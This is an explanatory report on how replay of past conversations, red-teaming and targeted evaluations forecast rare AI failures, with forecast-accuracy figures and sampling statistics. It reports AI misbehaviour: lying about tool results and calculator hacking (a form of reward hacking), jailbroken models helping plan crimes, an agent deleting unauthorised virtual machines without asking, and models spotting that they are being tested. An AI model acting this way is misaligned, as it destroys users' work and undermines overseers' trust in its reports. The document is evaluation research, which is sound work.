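# Simulation-based evaluation and red-teaming for rare, severe AI failures: what each can show

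## What do replay, red-teaming and targeted evaluations each measure?

Before releasing a large language model, the kind of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT, a developer tests what harm it could do and how often it is likely to misbehave once people use it. Many failures are frequent and fairly mild, such as inventing a fact. A few are severe but very rare in ordinary use, such as giving a user a workable plan for a killing. These rare, severe failures make up the model's tail risk.

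In replay, developers take recorded conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's last answer, and have the candidate model (the one awaiting release) write that answer instead. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or by other models, for inputs that make a model fail. A targeted evaluation is a test built in advance to measure one dangerous capability or one kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI has a replay method called Deployment Simulation, and explains what it thinks the method is good for in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, a post of 16 June 2026.

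A reassuring result from one of these methods is easy to mistake for one from another. To make the differences clear, this section uses the same example for all three, an assistant that helps a user commit a violent crime.

### One failure under each method

Replay measures how often a given misbehaviour occurs in ordinary traffic. For example, OpenAI tracks "Violent Wrongdoing", which covers complying with requests about violent harm or related crimes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues behind OpenAI's post, forecasts its rate for the model GPT-5.4. The researchers randomly sampled user messages from conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2. They kept each conversation up to the sampled message (the prefix) and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. A grader, in this case another language model with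 written instructions, then labelled each response as an instance of the misbehaviour or not.

The share of responses with the label estimates the misbehaviour's prevalence, or how common it is in real use. The forecast was 15.9 per 100,000 responses, and the same measurement on real traffic after release also gave 15.9. The exact match was partly luck. For GPT-5.2, the forecast in this category was 6.2 per 100,000 and the real rate was about 25. Across all categories and models, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

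A figure like 15.9 depends on both how often users ask for help with violence, which most never do, and how often the model complies. The same prevalence could come from a model that refuses nearly every violent request, or from one that grants every such request but gets them from only 16 users in 100,000.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and who can design inputs for the particular system they are testing. Instead of ordinary traffic, they may use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safety restrictions. If one attempt in five thousand produces a usable attack plan, that counts as a finding despite the 4,999 refusals. The red team in our example would very probably succeed, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*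 (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently get frontier systems to help plan dangerous or criminal activities. Red-teaming goes back to US military simulations of the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes early work on red-teaming language models by hand.

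Targeted evaluations can address whether the plan in a red team's transcript would be of any use to a criminal, which the transcript leaves open. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body, distinguishes tests of a model's maximum capability, which developers generally run before they add safeguards, from later tests of how well those safeguards hold. It also describes uplift studies, which are controlled trials with human subjects. In our example, an uplift study would give one group the assistant and another only web search, set both the same planning tasks, and compare how far each got.

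The difference between the groups is what Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call harmful capability uplift, the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They argue that safety research should treat it as a core measure. Uplift can differ sharply from replay and red-teaming results. For example, a response that repeats what any search engine would return counts as a failure in replay and a success for the red team, but provides almost no uplift.

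Targeted evaluations can be run without human subjects. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are a fixed set of user messages that made earlier models misbehave, and the score is the share of a new model's responses that are unsafe. GPT-5.4 scored 2.9% for violent wrongdoing.

### Prevalence and the worst reachable behaviour

The three methods concern two quantities. One is prevalence, and the other is the worst behaviour that anyone can get out of the model, whether or not anyone has yet tried.

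A model can answer the same input differently each time, so let p(x) be the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour when it receives input x. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Prevalence is the average of p(x) over the inputs users actually send. The worst case depends on the largest p(x) over all the inputs someone could send, and on how harmful the resulting output is.

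An average cannot exceed the maximum, so a high prevalence means the worst case is bad too, but the worst case can also be bad when prevalence is low. Suppose a jailbreak works every time, but only one message in a hundred million contains it. Its elicitation probability is 1, but it adds only 0.00000001 to prevalence, which no developer would notice. Replay weights inputs by how often past users sent them, whereas an attacker after release tries inputs until one works and can then reuse it or pass it on.

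An attacker can also succeed by repeating an input that usually fails. Jones and colleagues found many inputs with elicitation probabilities above zero but under 1%, including jailbreaks that the model usually refused. If the probability is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI's figures for violent wrongdoing show that results on difficult inputs can be only loosely related to results in ordinary traffic. The table compares the rate in real traffic with the score on Challenging Prompts for four successive models, using numbers from Williams and colleagues.

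| Model | Real traffic, per 100,000 responses | Unsafe share on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.7 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.9 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9 | 2.9% |

The two columns moved in opposite directions at all three steps, so a developer who used either one as a stand-in for the other would have been wrong about the direction of change each time. This is limited evidence, since it covers only one category and three steps, and changes of a point or two in the right-hand column may partly be noise. The right-hand column is also a score on a fixed list of prompts, not a true worst case, and a red team could find worse failures.

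A model can show no failures on difficult prompts and still fail in ordinary traffic. For extremism, all four models scored 0.0% unsafe on Challenging Prompts, while the rate in real traffic rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. If no input could make a model fail, the prevalence of failures would have to be zero, but a finite set of prompts without a failure is much weaker evidence.

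### Severity and expected harm

Prevalence counts failures without weighing them. If one response helps a user threaten a neighbour and another helps a user plan a massacre, each adds one to the count for violent wrongdoing. Severity is the missing quantity: the harm that a failure does when it happens. With it one can write down the expected harm of a given failure over some period:

expected harm = rate × exposure × harm per event

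The rate is the chance of the failure per response, exposure is the number of responses over the period, and harm per event is the severity in a chosen unit, such as money or deaths. Exposure matters a great deal for language models because, according to Jones and colleagues, they process billions of queries a day. A failure with a rate of one in ten million would happen about a hundred times in a billion responses.

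The expected damage from several kinds of failure is the sum of each one's probability times its damage. Engineers use the same sum in other fields. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives it as E(d) = Σ pᵢ · dᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and dᵢ is the damage it does.

Expected harm is a useful measure, but it can badly mislead. Suppose one failure happens once in 10,000 responses and does one unit of harm, and another happens once in 100 million responses and does 10,000 units. Over a billion responses, the first happens 100,000 times and the second ten times, so each has an expected harm of 100,000 units. But a developer can notice the first failure early, fix it and compensate people, whereas a single instance of the second may be an irreversible catastrophe.

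In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argue that risk is probability "and" consequence. They reject the popular formula of probability *times* consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They define risk as a full list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage. This list can be used to draw a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. The far end of the curve shows the risk of a catastrophe, which an average would hide.

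Sampling creates a more practical problem with averages. In a replay of one million responses, the first invented failure would appear about a hundred times, while the second would have roughly a 1% chance of appearing at all. An evaluator who calculated expected harm from that sample would almost certainly get half the true value, and couldn't tell from the data that the other half was missing.

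Kaplan and Garrick's list covers what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The testing methods match these three parts fairly well. Red-teaming adds scenarios to the list, replay supplies probabilities for the common ones, and targeted evaluations give some information about consequences. The match is only rough, because replay can also add scenarios when evaluators search the replayed responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. The list will always miss some scenarios, so Kaplan and Garrick recommend an extra entry, "other", with its own probability. A developer has to estimate that probability by judgement.

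### What is simulated, and what is real

Deployment Simulation replays real users' messages, and only the candidate model's response is new. This makes it much closer to real use than a simulation with invented users, which its name can suggest. The conversation ends with the new response, so no user reads it and pushes back, although the prefix may already contain several rounds of a user pressing the older model.

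In other tests, a language model plays the user. This allows conversations of any length, on any subject, but the simulated user may not behave like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 human participants on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). The simulated users were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and they lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

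*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, and the failures with simulated users differed from those with people. Both studies measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they caused harm. Still, a would-be criminal is likely to be evasive about his purpose, so a simulator that is too cooperative seems a poor substitute.

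A test can also simulate the tools an agent uses. When an agent runs a command or searches the web, the tool has to return a result, and replaying an old conversation does not restore the state of the world at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' replies when they replayed about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees. This hybrid method combines real users' requests with a simulated environment. It matters especially for severe failures, because an agent that deletes files or leaks data does its harm through tools.

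### OpenAI's division of labour

According to OpenAI's post, developers have tended to treat two goals of pre-release evaluation as one. The first is to see how a model behaves under stress, in situations that are very unlikely to occur in real traffic. The second is to learn what kinds of misbehaviour to expect in general, including new ones, and how often they will occur. OpenAI holds that "traditional evaluations", its term for collections of difficult, severe or adversarial prompts, remain crucial for the first goal. It considers Deployment Simulation a significant step forward on the second, for failures more common than about one in 200,000 messages.

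The post supports this by comparing the two methods on coverage, representativeness, test recognition and effort. It rates traditional evaluations as better for covering rare, severe failures that a developer wants to be sure of testing, and replay as better for covering the range of failures that real traffic is likely to bring. Traditional evaluations concentrate on risks that someone has already seen or predicted, while replay reflects current use above a certain prevalence. Traditional evaluations may also contain cues that let a model recognise a test, which real conversations mostly lack. Each traditional evaluation needs its own prompts and set-up, whereas replay needs its infrastructure built only once and can then reuse conversations and graders.

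The comparison comes from OpenAI, which built Deployment Simulation and tested it on its own models, but OpenAI calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial evaluations, red-teaming and targeted analysis of tail risks. The table's two columns also overlap more than they appear to, because OpenAI takes many of its traditional evaluations from real traffic too. Challenging Prompts, for example, differ from replay because someone chose the prompts for their difficulty.

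OpenAI's practice has so far matched the post. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its safety overview for the model still reports results on difficult requests from real traffic and human red-teamers, and on how agents handle requests to help plan violent attacks.

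## How does replaying past conversations work, and how accurate were its forecasts?

Deployment Simulation is based on the assumption that people will ask a new model much the same things as they asked the old one. In December 2025, OpenAI published a post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll on "production evaluations", a forerunner of the method. The June 2026 paper uses a slightly refined version of that post's categories of misaligned behaviour.

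### The five steps

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* divides the method into five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model and keep the prefix that ends with each one.
2. The candidate model writes the next response to each prefix, in a setting as close to the live product as the researchers can make it.
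3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misaligned behaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any important new kind to their list, fix the grader's written instructions for each kind, and measure what share of the responses each grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic with the new model. They check whether an important kind of misbehaviour was missing from the list, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

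In the paper's notation, r(X → Y) is the rate at which model X misbehaves on prefixes from model Y's conversations, and r(X) is the rate at which X misbehaves in real use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 based on prefixes from GPT-5.2 is r(5.4 → 5.2).

Step 2 covers only a single response. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found that this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Those estimates concern fairly common behaviour, though, and the method could still miss a harm that builds up over a long exchange.

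Everything after step 2 depends on the graders. In the main study, each grader was GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, with instructions for one category. It labelled only the last response. For misaligned behaviour, it also read the candidate's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), so a model whose reasoning no longer revealed its intentions would be harder to grade.

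Because the same grader labels the replayed responses and the real ones, its mistakes can cancel out in the comparison. Suppose a grader misses nine out of ten cases of a subtle deception. It might flag 2 responses per 100,000 in the replay and 2 per 100,000 after release, so the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate was 20 per 100,000. The accuracy figures below therefore show how well replay predicts the rate a grader will flag, which can differ from the true rate if the grader makes mistakes.

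OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier releases but has also reported problems with them. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms for fabricated facts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the grader for the same category as having lower precision, meaning more of its flags are wrong.

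### What the forecast study covered

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they removed identifying details first. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (which other companies' software uses to reach the models), the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. The results describe only the traffic that remained. Outside researchers can't see this data, but they can run a less accurate version of the method on public chat logs such as WildChat.

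The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's policies forbid or responses that could harm a vulnerable user, such as hate, self-harm, extremism, sexual content, and encouraging emotional dependence on the assistant. The other nine are mostly forms of deception or shirking, such as inventing a tool's results, claiming to be working in the background, and asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

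None of the 20 tracked behaviours is a mass-casualty failure. Violent wrongdoing and extremism come closest, but each category counts minor and extreme cases together. For GPT-5.4, even the rarest tracked behaviour appeared in about one response in 45,000. The study provides evidence about how well replay forecasts everyday misbehaviour, but very little about whether it could forecast failures such as a model helping with a biological weapon.

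For many of the tracked categories, the rate in everyday use is arguably the right thing to measure. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes OpenAI's shift from difficult prompts to real traffic because it matters little whether someone can jailbreak a model into hateful statements, as long as such statements are rare in practice. That reasoning works for harms that are small and spread out, but not for a weapon design, where a single success could cause severe harm.

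The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models had been in use. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts and statistical tests in advance. They filed a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, well after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The paper's main results use this second, "outcome-blinded" set. Blinding protects against adjusting the forecasts to fit the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have these forecasts when it decided to release the model. The real rates came from a two-week window that began a week after release.

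### How close the forecasts came

The researchers measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. A forecast of half the real rate and one of double the real rate both count as 2×. Because a rate of zero would make this ratio infinite, they add half a case to each count and one to each sample size, which turns zero cases in 200,000 responses into a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

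OpenAI reports that the largest errors were about ten times the median error of 1.5×. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
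| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any method that gets this rough ordering right will score well. For GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives a correlation just under 0.9, about the same as the simulation's. Both methods have a median error of about 1.5×, but the worst error is under 6× using GPT-5.2's rates and 21× using the simulation.

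Williams and colleagues registered exactly this comparison as their first hypothesis, and the data did not support it. Their test scores a forecast rate p by how improbable it makes the real outcome, which is K flagged responses in a sample of N:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The researchers also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This mistake made the simulation look better, but even with it the result was not significant (p = 0.20).

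This test's score depends on absolute rates, so even a clear success on the rarest categories would barely have changed the result. Fabricated facts counted against the simulation about 70 times as much as extremism counted in its favour.

The simulation looks more accurate than the old rates where behaviour changed a lot. Its error was smaller than theirs in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5× between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only three of the nine that changed less. The split itself favours the simulation in the first group, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5× for every category in that group. A developer also can't make this split before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

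Still, the simulation sometimes predicted changes in failure rates that developers would have missed if they had assumed the old rates would hold. GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate.

Williams and colleagues' main result is that the simulation predicted whether rates of forbidden content would rise or fall more reliably than Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI already used in release decisions. Across three releases, in the categories that both methods cover, the real rate changed by at least 1.5× in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

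Three of the baseline's six misses were ties on extremism, where the models' identical scores of 0.0% predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. Counting ties as misses is fair if the question is whether a developer would have received a warning. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the baseline in seven of ten, a much smaller gap. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

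To compare the sizes of the errors, the researchers first had to convert scores on Challenging Prompts into estimated rates in real traffic. For each category, they fitted a line (on logarithmic scales) relating the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to their real rates, then used it to estimate a rate for GPT-5.4. With only three points per line, the estimates could be far off. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line implied a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

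The simulation did better than these converted rates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05), but the researchers say the result should not be called confirmatory. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in their baseline calculation, and fixing it made the baseline stronger. Before the fix, the same forecasts had beaten the baseline in eight categories (p = 0.006). The team made only the 6 March forecasts before the release, and those did not significantly beat either baseline.

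These results suggest that replay usually estimates the rate of common misbehaviour to within a factor of two or three, and that it can detect large changes that difficult prompts miss. Nobody has yet shown that its estimates are more accurate on average than assuming the next model will behave like the last one.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study's forecasts, and no existing evaluation tested for it because it was new.

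Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release, ran their automated audit on the responses, and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before release. This is an advantage over a fixed set of prompts, and it shows that replay can bring out a behaviour absent from the old conversations, since the new model writes the response.

This result is thin evidence that audits catch new failures in general. The audit found the only significant new misalignment that the researchers knew of in this traffic, calculator hacking, but the test was retrospective and the behaviour was common. The researchers call it limited positive evidence. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new, but that result covers only behaviours above roughly 3 in 100,000 responses, and it assumes that the audit detects every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in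 the sample.

The same behaviour then produced the study's worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it roughly tripled.

A few clear examples are enough to find a behaviour in a simulation, but forecasting its rate is much harder because the simulation must trigger it as often as real use does. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, so the error mattered little, but nothing in the method would make it more accurate for a dangerous behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

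In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it saw no calculator hacking when it simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. The company had improved its simulation by then, and the behaviour may well have disappeared. But an earlier forecast was too low by a factor of 21, so a zero from the simulation needs checking against real traffic.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live product, or because people write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This simulation uses the same model and prefixes as the live product, so if its rate differs from GPT-5.4's real rate by more than chance would explain, the test environment must be the cause.

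To find the effect of the prefixes, they compared GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's conversations with its rate on its own conversations, both in the simulation. The two effects multiply to give the full error:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the effect of the old prefixes and the second is the effect of the environment, and the two can cancel. If the old prefixes double the measured rate and the environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right only because the errors offset each other, and it may be badly wrong for the next model. Some of the accurate forecasts in the study may be partly due to this kind of luck.

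The environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated responses through different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. That would help explain the large error for calculator hacking, since the behaviour depends on how the model's browser tool works.

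OpenAI considers this good news, since engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will write. This is reasonable, but the study covers four closely related models over about eight months, during which people's use of ChatGPT probably changed only gradually. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a release that suddenly lets the model do new things, such as run code or send messages.

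For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour in the traffic varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model, may explain part of this. The researchers drew their prefixes from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

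A developer can measure how much of the error comes from the environment before release, because this only requires replaying the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, using GPT-5.5 as the current model. The median error was 1.2× for forbidden content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for forbidden content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not.

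OpenAI also stopped comparing simulated rates for the new model with real rates for the old one. It simulated both models instead, so that any bias common to both simulations would cancel out. From this comparison, it predicted that sexual content that breaks its rules would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that harmful responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. The company tested each category separately at a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of tests. This method will flag about one in ten of the categories that haven't changed.

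Step 5 has been hard to keep up. In April 2026 OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, saying that the method was experimental and its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates, and it said it would make such checks a priority in future. Each improvement to the simulation makes the old accuracy figures less relevant to the new version, so a developer who wants a track record has to keep running the old version alongside the new one.

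### Replaying coding agents with simulated tools

Coding agent sessions are the hardest to replay. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single session, many of which change something that later calls depend on. Rebuilding the exact state of all the systems involved is often impossible.

Letting the candidate model use live systems instead is dangerous in practice, as OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. A user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost.

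To avoid this danger, Williams and colleagues replaced the real tools with a second language model, the tool simulator. They replayed only employees' Codex sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. The sessions came from GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 was the candidate.

The simulator had four aids. It had access to the original session, so it could return the same result when the candidate made the same tool call as the older model. It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run many of the candidate's commands. It could search a database of past tool calls and their results for examples of typical replies. It also had read-only access to some network services.

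To measure realism, the researchers gave another model two versions of the end of a session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A judge that cannot tell them apart would pick the simulated version half the time. The judge picked it in 11.6% of cases without the aids and 49.5% with all of them. The researchers had used AI agents to improve the instructions of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the final figure comes from a judge that had become harder to fool. However, they used only one judge, GPT-5.4. The simulator ran on the same model, so the judge may miss the same flaws the simulator does.

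OpenAI repeated the test for later models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The judge picked the simulated version in 42% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The sessions and models differ, so the drop from 49.5% may not mean that the simulator got worse. A stronger judge may be better at spotting the same flaws. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that inconsistencies in simulated tool replies can show the candidate model that it is being tested and change its behaviour, and that developers must keep checking the results against live use.

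Some evidence suggests that the rates are realistic too. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. The second check is especially useful because it concerns relatively severe behaviour.

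OpenAI grades the severity of such behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 34 flags at level 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. Neither had any at level 4. OpenAI says it has only ever seen level 4 flags as false positives or in artificial tests of the monitor. It therefore has no real cases to check the simulation against at the most serious level.

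The realism test score is an average over sessions that are nearly all harmless, so a score near 50% does not fill this gap. OpenAI put the level-3 rate for GPT-5.5 at 0.01%, which would be about 12 of the study's roughly 120,000 sessions. If the simulator got the consequences wrong in all 12, and the judge noticed every time, the score would fall by about 0.005 percentage points.

The judge also assesses whether a reply looks plausible, but a plausible reply may not be the one the real system would have given. Suppose an agent finds a colleague's password in a file and tries it on a server. "Access denied" and "access granted" are both plausible replies. If the simulator writes the first and the real server would have let the agent in, the replay shows a failed attempt where real use would have produced a breach. The opposite error would add a breach that could never have happened. Either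 error can change the rest of the session, because the agent's next steps depend on the reply.

The simulator's aids are likely to help least with new kinds of severe failure. Williams and colleagues note that the original session becomes less useful when the candidate takes a very different path from the older model, which a new kind of severe failure would often involve. A database of ordinary tool calls will contain few disasters. Read-only access reveals the contents of a production database but not what would break if the agent deleted it.

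Researchers outside OpenAI have faced the same limit. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents for the digital bank Nubank with simulated customers and simulated tool results. They compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent that Nubank had already deployed. The versions' average scores in simulation correlated highly with their average scores in real use, but this is only four data points. The researchers state that their simulation does not test the bank's actual back-end systems.

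Nubank can tolerate this because it uses simulation only to decide which agents are worth trying on real customers. It then compares the new agent with the old one in a live experiment, so if the simulation was wrong, the harm is limited to some annoyed customers. OpenAI can similarly check its forecasts of common misbehaviour by counting cases after release. For a catastrophic failure, the equivalent check would be waiting to see whether it happens.

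## How rare can a failure be before replay is likely to miss it?

Replay can reveal a failure only if it appears in at least one of the sampled responses. OpenAI says, for example, that a run of one million conversations is unlikely to find a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a response contains the failure, and N the number of responses in the sample. Each response avoids the failure with probability 1 − p. If the responses are independent, the chance that all N of them avoid it is

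(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

The approximation is very close when p is small. Np is the number of failures the developer should expect in the sample. In OpenAI's example, with one response per conversation, Np is 0.1, so the chance of seeing no failure is e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, e^(−Np) must fall to 0.05, so Np must be about 3 (−ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0). The developer would need about 30 million responses, which would contain three failures on average.

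The same calculation also puts an upper bound on the failure rate when a developer has sampled N responses and found no failures. If the true rate were above 3/N, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%, so 3/N is a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in a million responses gives an upper bound of 3 in a million, or about 1 in 330,000, so a failure 30 times as common as the one in OpenAI's example could still be present.

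Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the rule to WildChat. They replayed about 100,000 of its conversations and note that a failure needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A count of zero for biological risk, a category they tracked but the main forecast study did not, would therefore still be consistent with a rate of 3 in 100,000. WildChat holds about a million conversations, so an outside researcher who replayed all of them would have only about a 10% chance of finding OpenAI's one-in-ten-million failure.

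Replay is more likely to miss the failure if the failure rate is per conversation, because replay normally tests one response from each conversation. If conversations contain five responses on average, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations happens once in 50 million responses. A replay of a million responses would miss it about 98% of the time.

### Why one study has several thresholds

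OpenAI's post puts the limit of its method at about 1 in 200,000 messages, while the research paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives about 1 in 35,000 for new kinds of misbehaviour. The figures differ because they describe different tasks and samples.

The post does not derive its figure of 1 in 200,000, but it matches the roughly 200,000 conversations that the study drew from each of the three earlier models. A failure that rare should appear once on average in a sample of that size, but there is a 37% chance that it will not appear. The figure is therefore about the lowest rate at which replay has a fair chance of finding a case. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires a rate of 3 in 200,000, or about 1 in 67,000.

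The paper's figure comes from a stricter calculation, which Williams and colleagues registered in advance for their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations. They had about 700,000 conversations and assumed the audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They also assumed there were at most ten new kinds, and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any kind above the threshold.

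To keep the total risk at 5%, they divided it equally among the ten possible kinds, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is then the rate at which a sample of 700,000 has a 0.5% chance of containing nine cases or fewer. For rare events, the number of cases closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number λ:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005

The solution is λ ≈ 20, so the failure rate must be high enough to produce about 20 cases on average for auditors to be confident of getting ten. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a rate of 1 in 35,000.

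Before release, a developer has no real conversations with the new model to audit. If the developer ran the same audit on 200,000 replayed responses, with the same assumptions, the threshold would rise to 20 in 200,000, or 1 in 10,000. The table compares these requirements.

| Sample size | Requirement | Rarest failure that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | One case on average | 1 in 200,000 |
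| 200,000 | 95% chance of at least one case | 1 in 67,000 |
| 200,000 | Ten cases of each new kind, with up to ten kinds | 1 in 10,000 |
| 700,000 | 95% chance of at least one case | 1 in 230,000 |
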